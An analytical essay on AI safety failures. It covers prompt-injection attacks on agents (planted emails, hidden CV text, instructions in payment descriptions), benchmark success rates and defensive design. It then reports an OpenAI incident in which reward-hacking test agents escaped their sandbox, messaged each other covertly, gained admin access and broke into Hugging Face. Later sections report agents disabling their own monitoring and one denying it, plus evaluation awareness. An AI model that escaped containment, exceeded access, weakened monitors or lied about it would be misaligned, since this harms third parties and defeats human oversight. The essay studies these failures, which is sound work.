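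Developers can train a model to give their own instructions priority, and they can mark the CV as data. Both measures make an attack less likely to work, but neither rules it out. Blocking suspicious phrases is even weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording them. A model that disregarded every instruction in a document would be much less useful, since people want agents to follow the steps in a manual or act on a colleague's emailed request. This may be why experts call the risk "a feature not a bug," as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

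### From the naming in 2022 to the admissions of December 2025

Willison named the flaw in September 2022. According to David C, people first reported it as a way to make a system execute commands, and only later understood that the problem was more fundamental. In 2025, researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH published one of the first major papers on limiting the damage through a system's design, instead of relying on the model to resist attacks.

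David C concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be, and warned readers about any product that claims to stop it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'."

OpenAI was announcing an update to Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. The company had trained an automated attacker that tests each attack in a simulation before using it. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI then retrained the agent to resist such attacks. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to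 prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks.

Both statements are forecasts, and David C's reasoning applies to current language models. Someone may still build a model that keeps instructions and data apart, but a company that deploys agents today can't plan on that.

### One attempt and many attempts

Developers measure how vulnerable their models are to prompt injection by attacking them and counting how often the attacks work. The most widely shared test grew out of public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions in a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI security. For the test, Gray Swan selected 1,804 of the competitors' attacks that worked on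 several models, and runs them in 37 scenarios that involve coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen.

Anthropic reported in its September 1, 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that attacks succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07 percent. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and limits, usually published at release.) An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That chance was 9.2 percent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent for most of the others.

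Success over many attempts matters because a failed attempt usually costs an attacker very little. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, because the chance of failing every time is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07 percent, an attacker would need nearly 1,000 independent attempts for an even chance.

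Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an earlier Anthropic model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. From that rate, the formula would predict 38 percent success within ten attempts and more than 99 percent within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. The model probably gave in early in some scenarios and resisted every attempt in others. When scenarios differ in this way, the formula overstates the danger from an attacker who simply keeps trying, though it can understate the danger from one who learns from each failure.

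### Why one success rate is not enough

Anthropic acknowledges that a model can resist every attack in a fixed collection and still fail against a new one. It therefore also has Gray Swan run an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios themselves. The next table gives the results for Fable 5.1, with and without detectors that inspect incoming text for injected instructions. In the browser test, the protected version also had auto mode, Anthropic's automated review of an agent's actions.

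| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, unprotected | Scenarios broken, unprotected | Successful attempts, protected | Scenarios broken, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
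| Browsing, attacks written for an older model | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The two coding tests used the same 40 scenarios, and only the attacker changed. The attack success rate against another Anthropic model, Opus 5, rose from 2.68 percent to 90.93 percent when Gray Swan replaced the original attacker with the stronger one. A success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker much more dangerous than a real one, since criminals don't know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. That is reasonable, but criminals also have access to AI models that keep improving. OpenAI found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, successfully attacked an earlier OpenAI model in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers.

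Safeguards can also interfere with each other. A filter meant to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking made the product easier to hijack, because it hands requests it detects as related to hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, about 64 percent of requests went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 might not have resisted every attack on its own, because the filter had removed the requests that looked most like hacking.

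A test in which every attack fails can also be misread. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In the later test with 110 scenarios, attackers again failed in every scenario with auto mode on, but succeeded in seven with the protections off. Even with no failures in 110 scenarios, the model's true failure rate on similar scenarios could be as high as about 3 percent. The test also used attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so it could not show what an attacker might achieve by working directly against the new defenses.

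Scores also go out of date. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0 percent in the model's own system card. It was 4.8 percent in the next system card, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and begun counting answers from fallback models.

Nevertheless, the models have improved a great deal. In Anthropic's February 2026 results, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. Seven months later, the rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 for this kind of work was 0.07 percent, though the two tests may have differed. In coding, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 had succeeded, but that result looks less impressive now that a stronger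 attacker has broken nearly every coding scenario.

OpenAI's results are harder to compare because it uses its own tests. In August 2026 it reported that direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, worked on its GPT-5.6 Sol model about 0.05 percent of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives rates of 2.94 to 3.77 percent for three GPT-5.6 models when the attack was hidden in material the agent read. The following month, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

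### Falling rates and rising exposure

The total harm from prompt injection can grow even as models get better at resisting it. Suppose that in one year agents come across 10,000 hostile web pages and obey one in 100 of them, which results in 100 hijackings. The next year's model obeys only one in 1,000, but more people use agents and more criminals target them, so agents come across a million hostile pages and are hijacked 1,000 times. To keep the total steady, the success rate of attacks has to fall as fast as encounters with hostile pages multiply, but a system card can report only the success rate.

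The harm from each hijacking also depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only summarize an inbox may give its user a false summary, but one that can also send mail may let an attacker steal private messages. If a company adds permissions because the new model is more robust, its losses could grow even if it has fewer hijackings.

Losses are also likely to come in clusters, because thousands of people may use identical copies of one agent. A phishing email fools some employees and not others, but wording that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on many of the others until the developer responds. Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. A year with few losses is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if each agent failed separately, since the same average loss could come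 as many small thefts or be concentrated in a single week.

### Whether vendors and customers have normalized the flaw

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's theory of the Shuttle accidents to AI in an essay called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. In the passages that Willison quotes, Rehberger argues that companies treat a model's output as reliable and safe even though models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has written part of the input. More and more systems let this output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so vendors and customers mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. They become less careful or skip human oversight because "it worked last time."

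Rehberger's description of the flaw is accurate. The claim about how companies respond to it is harder to establish, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company gave its agents more freedom because nothing bad had happened or because its tests had improved.

Events in 2026 made the flaw harder to dismiss as theoretical. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that used the same flaw to break AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools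 for such attacks by August.

A test at the Dutch bank bunq shows how little access an attacker may need. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) explain that their security company could send a customer two euro cents with an instruction in the payment's description. When the customer asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the instruction could lead it to present a convincing phishing message. The danger came from the customer's trust in the assistant, so the assistant did not need the power to move money.

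These cases show that criminals are interested and products are vulnerable, but they are little help in estimating how much money people have lost. A count of publicly known losses would be incomplete, because a victim may never notice that an agent has leaked a file, or may blame the leak on a stolen password.

Developers' conduct only partly fits Rehberger's account. Anthropic publishes its failures in detail, including the 57 percent rate, and OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent because of attacks its own staff had found. Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code could count for or against that account. Auto mode adds a check on every risky action, but it also removes most human approvals, and Rehberger warns about skipping human oversight. Anthropic defended the decision with its test of planted commands, in which the automated reviewer did far better than people.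 If the company had merely grown used to the flaw, it would more likely have pointed to months without a disaster.

Rehberger's account fits some customers better, such as the Claude Code users who switch off permission checks. Some of them may work in a sandbox or have nothing valuable within the agent's reach, but probably not all of them have considered the risk.

Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a loss that made headlines. Developers evidently cared to some extent, since they were already measuring attacks and retraining models around that time. The worry is more plausible for the much larger number of companies that build products on these models. David C recalls that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a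 decade of breaches. Website owners who had waited too long could still adopt a real fix, but companies that delay on prompt injection may only be able to put tighter limits on agents their staff already rely on.

"AI safety debt" is safety work that an organization postpones while it continues to build on a known weakness. It resembles technical debt in programming, where a shortcut saves time now but makes later changes harder. For example, a firm lets an agent read email from strangers and approve invoices, and plans to add a separate check later. After a year, 100 routines depend on the arrangement, and the check would slow all of them down. The missing check is a debt because the firm can still add it. Calling the flaw in the model a debt would wrongly suggest that someone could fix it.

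### The case for accepting a residual rate

Accepting some successful attacks can reasonably be seen as ordinary risk management. Employees fall for phishing emails too, and firms keep using email but limit how much a clerk can pay without a second signature, keep backups and watch for unusual transfers. David C recommends treating prompt injection the same way, as a residual risk that organizations manage through careful design and operation. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C adds, it may not be a good use for a language model. Under British safety law, such a risk would be tolerable only while somebody keeps looking for affordable ways to reduce it.

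This does not really contradict Rehberger, who objects to companies that trust the model, not to those that assume it will fail and limit the consequences. The two sides might disagree about how many deployments have strong limits. No developer's success rates can show that, because the limits depend on how each customer sets up its agents.

The comparison with employees also understates one danger. If a firm caps each agent's payments at €50, but 10,000 identical agents obey the same hidden text on the same afternoon, the firm could lose €500,000. It would also need a limit on its agents' total payments and a way to stop them all at once.

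### Designing for a permanent flaw

A designer who treats prompt injection as permanent assumes that an attacker has taken control of the agent. According to David C, the worst outcome of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The most important protections are therefore ordinary software rules that limit the agent no matter what the model produces, such as a spending cap or a list of approved recipients.

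David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to the level of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no more access to the payroll system than a stranger does. It could still sort the messages and draft replies for an employee to send.

Designers can also keep private data away from untrusted text. Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and take action for the user. Suppose an assistant must find a hotel and book it with the company's card. One agent could read hotel websites without access to the card or the company's files, and return only a hotel's name, a date and a price. A separate program would check the price against a budget and make the booking without processing the websites' text. A hostile page could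 still lead the agent to choose a bad hotel, but it could not make the agent leak the company's files, because the agent never had them.

Separation helps less when the attacker's goal is to change the model's answer. Limited permissions reduce the number of ways an agent can do harm, but they don't make its judgments trustworthy. A hidden line in a CV can win a candidate an interview even if the recruiter's model has no access to anything else. A firm could compare the model's scores with a sample graded by people, or use the model only to pick out facts that somebody can check, such as qualifications.

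OpenAI gives users similar advice. It suggests logging out of accounts the task doesn't need, and giving the agent a narrow task instead of telling it to review all email and take whatever action is needed. It also tells users to check confirmation requests carefully, which is the weakest of these measures, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers noticed. David C recommends logging failed actions, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and the logs may reveal early attempts before one succeeds.

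Publishing attack success rates for every release would keep the flaw visible after it has stopped being news. The figures need to cover single and repeated attempts, each kind of task, and results with and without safeguards. Developers also need to keep running an old test for a while after introducing a harder one, as Anthropic did with its two coding attackers. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a worse score reflects a weaker model or a better attacker. Publication also lets developers correct past errors, as Anthropic did when it disclosed in the Fable 5.1 system card that Gray Swan had mislabeled some earlier runs.

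Customers can use such figures to decide which model should read untrusted text, and the newest one may not be the best choice. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64 percent of the time, compared with 0.28 percent for the older Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 system card. At that pace, a customer who compares models once a year will usually rely on figures for a model that has been replaced.

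## Warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion

An agent can do harm while working on the task its developer gave it, even without a prompt injection that makes it obey a stranger. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the test, an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by unintended means.

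In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem that affects every leading language model. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has found, but others still get through. OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble in the seven weeks before the intrusion, and the tests continued.

### From late May to the restart on July 7

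In May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving each other messages in an internal software store, which the company had provided so that they could download programs. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the store this way and also saw agents on the internet without permission. OpenAI has not published the team's conclusions or named anyone the team told.

On June 27 a security tool detected unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking the hacking test and found that the agents were using the software store to post messages to each other and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. They had correctly identified the behavior two weeks before the intrusion, but they seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the store on June 26.

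Other staff discovered that access only because the store broke down after the agents' activity overloaded it late on July 4. An alert the next day led responders to the unauthorized accounts. They took the store offline and canceled the agents' credentials. Over July 5 and 6, they blocked the weaknesses they knew of and reported them to the software's maker. According to OpenAI's event log, a rebuilt store was online early on July 6, but the company's blog post lists the rebuilding under July 8.

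The rebuilding also erased the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know about the board at the time and did not see why communication between the agents mattered. But one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it eight days before the July 5 alert.

The tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. The people involved had some reason to think they had fixed the problem, since they had blocked the known route to administrator access. But they had repaired the store without changing the agents. NASA made a similar mistake after the first known loss of foam from the Shuttle's bipod ramp, when it closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the damaged tiles. Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

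### How OpenAI found out about the intrusion

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13, and nobody at OpenAI knew. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19 a security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network. The agents' attack on that network had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and at first nobody connected the two. On July 20 investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on July 21. The disclosure might have taken longer if the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems, although Hugging Face had also found traces that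 pointed to OpenAI.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. The company already had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior.

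OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well the models could hack without restrictions. That is a fair reason to disable a filter that blocks hacking requests, but a weaker reason to go without a monitor, which can read an agent's reasoning without changing the test result.

### "Could" and "should"

On August 26, OpenAI published its technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company wrote in the report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," and in the blog post that they "should have."

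"Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, whereas using "should" admits that somebody ought to have acted. OpenAI went further in the post and said that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. In the technical report, it said more cautiously that it was still reviewing its processes.

The difference in wording may be an accident of drafting, though OpenAI had legal reasons to be careful. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company earlier that week, and that other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. Legal caution would explain the guarded report, but not the franker post on the same day. Axios and Forlini both quoted the "could" version, so many readers probably never saw the admission.

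Both versions also use hindsight as an excuse, but it is a weaker one than it seems. On June 27 the responders already knew that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had approved, although they didn't yet know how much this mattered.

### What employees had told executives

Two employees had raised a broader concern months earlier, the New York Times reported on September 29. They emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the article, which also appeared in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The newspaper had seen the messages.

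OpenAI responded in general terms. According to a Chinese summary of the article, 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has channels for raising them, and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers report. He added that OpenAI knew it had to improve faster and had slowed some of its research. But outside researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first disregarded the security flaws they reported.

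The emails matter because the employees complained about monitoring, and OpenAI later admitted that its chain-of-thought monitors had not been running on the tests. But it is unclear whether the employees had asked for those particular monitors.

These employees warned people with the power to act, unlike the nurses who had stopped reporting faults because nobody fixed them. OpenAI also had a formal procedure for raising concerns. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, prohibits retaliation and allows anonymous reports. Such a policy can protect employees who send warnings, but it can't make executives act on those warnings.

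### Why the tests continued

One possible explanation is that staff had grown used to reward hacking. A developer that sees models cheat every week may treat another case as routine, as NASA's managers treated foam loss as "in-family." OpenAI's description of the problem gives this some support. The company says that most cheating consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website, and that developers sometimes want an agent to find a clever shortcut. Other companies' models misbehave too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

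Familiarity would explain the June 27 decision especially well, because the suspicious activity came from a hacking test and responders had a ready explanation for agents that behaved like hackers. However, OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons, and the staff may have thought that the network controls would hold. Familiarity can't explain why nobody reacted to the rise in complex cheating during training, because OpenAI measured that rise only after the incident.

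Information also got lost between teams, which is the best documented of the explanations and a clear example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The team that saw agents on the internet in May, the responders who found the message board in June and the leaders who handled the July outage each knew part of what was happening. OpenAI says that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take specialists from several teams.

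Still, better communication might not have been enough. The on-call staff knew about the message board and let the test continue. They might have decided differently if they had also known that agents had reached the internet a month earlier. But even if OpenAI had passed every fact along, it would still have needed a rule about which facts justify stopping a test.

When the executives replied to the two employees, they gave the release schedule as their reason for continuing. This is strong, direct evidence of production pressure, but there is almost none elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports a related criticism by David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports. Robinson argued that the company thrives by trial and error, that this approach "guarantees periodic failures," and that the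 failures grow as the models become more capable.

Nothing published so far connects the schedule to the advice of June 27 or the restart of July 7. Two days is a short pause after agents had gained administrator access to an internal service, but one would also expect a short pause if people thought they had fixed the problem. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a launch date was not an obvious reason to hurry its tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

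The remaining explanation is that the danger was new. OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. METR counted roughly 700 participating agents, and one of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack had come as a surprise. The agents also used previously unknown software flaws. A responder in June could hardly have predicted all this from messages in a software store.

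The novelty of the danger is a better excuse for underestimating it than for failing to pass on what OpenAI staff had seen. By the end of June, they had already observed forbidden communication, forbidden internet access and agents moving between internal systems. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the industry's recent incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them he blamed both models improving faster than expected and things the company could do better.

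The most likely explanation combines these. Information was lost between teams, so people did not connect the signs. Each sign looked harmless because it was familiar, and people did not see how bad the outcome could be because this kind of incident was new. The executives' reply suggests that schedule pressure was one reason the tests were poorly monitored.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

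This account rests heavily on what OpenAI chose to publish. The company also invited in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who spent six days at its offices and read more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the period for study, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. Their review did not cover the May incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies.

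OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where METR notes it in the text. The investigators accepted no payment. They admit that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of the wording, but they stand by their findings. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

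The investigators learned much about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but no outsider reviewed the decisions of OpenAI's staff as closely. Nobody outside the company can say whether the team that saw the message board in May warned anyone, why the on-call staff let the test run, or who approved the restart and what they knew. After the *Challenger* disaster, the Presidential Commission could answer such questions about the O-rings because it questioned managers in public and published their memos. The state investigations may eventually produce similar documents.

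OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urge the company to keep this promise. If the access covers internal alerts and decisions as well as the models, outsiders could examine the next warning before an incident occurs.

### A new rule for stopping tests

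OpenAI shut down the prototype and related models, delayed its next model, Astra, and paused some training. Few of the other organizations in these cases did as much before someone died. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that developers may have to slow down to give society time to prepare. In late August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

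OpenAI is also centralizing its incident handling. It already had a response plan for AI safety, and is adding rules on which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. These rules address the gaps of June and July, since staff would have to escalate evidence that agents are coordinating without permission, regardless of how those on call interpreted it.

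The most important change is that when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These alerts page staff at any hour. On June 27, before this rule existed, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

The rule will often interrupt important work if the monitors are often wrong. Dangerous runs are probably rare, so most alerts could be false even if the monitors are good, as happens on hospital wards. People who had paused important work for dozens of false alerts might start declaring alerts false too quickly, or ask for a higher alert threshold. OpenAI has not published its monitors' false-alarm rate. It is building a way to shut down tests automatically if nobody answers a page, which would help when staff are asleep but not when they answer and misjudge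 the alert.

The plan also depends on models continuing to reveal their intentions in their chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much that reasoning can reveal about misbehavior. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. If the reasoning becomes less informative, the monitors may raise fewer alerts even though the agents behave no better, and staff could easily mistake the drop in alerts for progress.

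The new escalation rules also need people with the time and authority to follow them, and it is unclear who those people will be. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, along with other safety units. The company may have moved the people and their duties elsewhere.

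### The disclosure procedure of September 16

OpenAI's new rules for publishing incidents followed a second embarrassment, when Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI agents had used a German wiki to communicate and that the company's leaders had known for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the company had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident but saw the wiki case as a research finding. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

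The classification mattered because OpenAI had a standard procedure for security incidents but none for reporting unexpected behavior by its models. NASA had a similar problem when managers recorded a foam loss as an "action" instead of an anomaly, which kept it out of the documents for *Columbia*'s readiness review.

Under the procedure OpenAI announced on September 16, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks.

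| Track | Time until publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, usually a complex case involving other companies | Longer, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice |

Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI intends to favor publishing a case even when it is unsure how significant the case is. This is a good rule for early signs, which rarely look important by themselves. Security, legal and other obligations can delay publication of the details. An employee who wants a case published but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

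The deadlines limit how long OpenAI can hold back a case that staff have recognized, but not how long staff take to recognize one. The earliest of the six cases the company published on September 16 dated from the previous October. One of the six involved an unreleased model that had written instructions to itself to ignore the developer's messages. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two of the cases it published in mid-October, both of which it rated "critical". By then it had published 19 cases, most from May or June. A backlog is normal when a procedure is new, so the delay for cases that arise from now on will be a better test of it.

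The right to escalate also has a weakness, because it leads to senior leadership, and the two employees in the New York Times report had already written to top executives without success. A stronger right would allow appeals to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety independently of management.

Whether employees use the right also depends on what they think happens to people who speak up. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. They wrote to the company's safety committees that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that staff no longer knew what the rules allowed. WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to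 safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied punishing them for being outspoken and said they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI called this a "breach of trust," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. Even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, colleagues who don't know the details may become more cautious. According to the letter, employees could also disagree openly before the dismissals. That is compatible with the New York Times report, because a company can let people speak freely and still ignore them. If the letter is right, fear as well as futility now discourages OpenAI employees from speaking up, and prompt publication would help mainly with futility.

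### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent then denied it. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

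These cases matter for the July reforms, which rely on monitors to detect what people miss. If an agent can weaken a monitor during ordinary work, a month without alerts is poor evidence that nothing happened. Somebody has to check regularly that the monitors are running, preferably with a system the agents can't reach.

"Benign" could also become a familiar label. OpenAI found that persistence on impossible tasks had contributed to the July intrusion, so an agent's persistence is no reason to worry less. But the company published the cases and left the question open, whereas NASA tended to close foam anomalies for reasons that did not explain them.

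### Whether frequent disclosures hold attention

Publishing many cases of agents misbehaving could keep people alert, or it could teach them that misbehavior is common and has few consequences. Habituation research suggests the second is a risk, because responses decline fastest when a signal is weak and frequent. OpenAI's cases may have been weak signals, since most harmed nobody outside the company.

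The press was still interested after a month, covering the six cases of September, the four of mid-October and the two of October 20. But the headlines favored the strangest cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) put a model that had removed its "obligation to be subservient" in the headline, and *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* (Moon, 2026) led with the agents' interference with their monitoring system. A fifth report of a model copying answers from a website would probably get much less coverage, even if such copying had become more common.

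The subject was still in the news in late November, but the focus had shifted. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarizes an Axios report that staff at both companies feared new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely and accused managers of putting the race to win above safety. A handful of articles can't show whether coverage per case was rising or falling, and continued coverage of AI risk doesn't mean that a particular flaw was getting attention.

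It is unclear whether officials kept paying attention to the cases published later. Alabama's subpoena and the requests to preserve documents show that they noticed the attack on Hugging Face, but these came by late August, before OpenAI began its regular disclosures.

Nineteen cases could mean that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than other companies' agents, or that OpenAI looks harder for misbehavior and publishes more of what it finds. If readers treat every case as a scandal, other developers will have a reason not to publish their own. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits," and wants laws that cover such events.

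Regular publication may matter most to employees. Someone who flagged an odd message board and saw the case published two weeks later would know that a colleague had read the report, even if nobody could yet stop agents from cheating. OpenAI could check whether this works by counting how many cases employees flag each month, how many it declines to publish, and how often an appeal to senior leadership changes the decision. If employees stopped flagging cases while the monitors kept finding them, that would be an early sign that they had given up.

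## Findings that recur in AI developers' safety reports

Many chronic findings about AI models never produce an event like those in OpenAI's incident disclosures, which have a date and sometimes a victim. They appear as a paragraph or a chart in one system card, and as a similar paragraph in the next card a few weeks later. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is one example. Developers have reported it since 2025, and nobody has a complete fix. It also weakens the evidence for most of the other safety results in the same cards.

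An AI model may recognize a test from an implausible detail, such as a company that keeps all its secrets in one conveniently named file. Its good behavior in that test is then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, just as a clean kitchen is weak evidence of a restaurant's usual hygiene if the cooks recognized the health inspector. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study in which Needham and colleagues suggested that developers measure this ability to recognize tests, called evaluation awareness, separately in future tests.

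### How developers have measured it

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that in about 13 percent of the conversations in its automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. In this audit, another AI model plays out scenarios with the model being tested. The company treated the finding as an urgent reason to make its scenarios more realistic. The head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described more signs of test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 in a talk called *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

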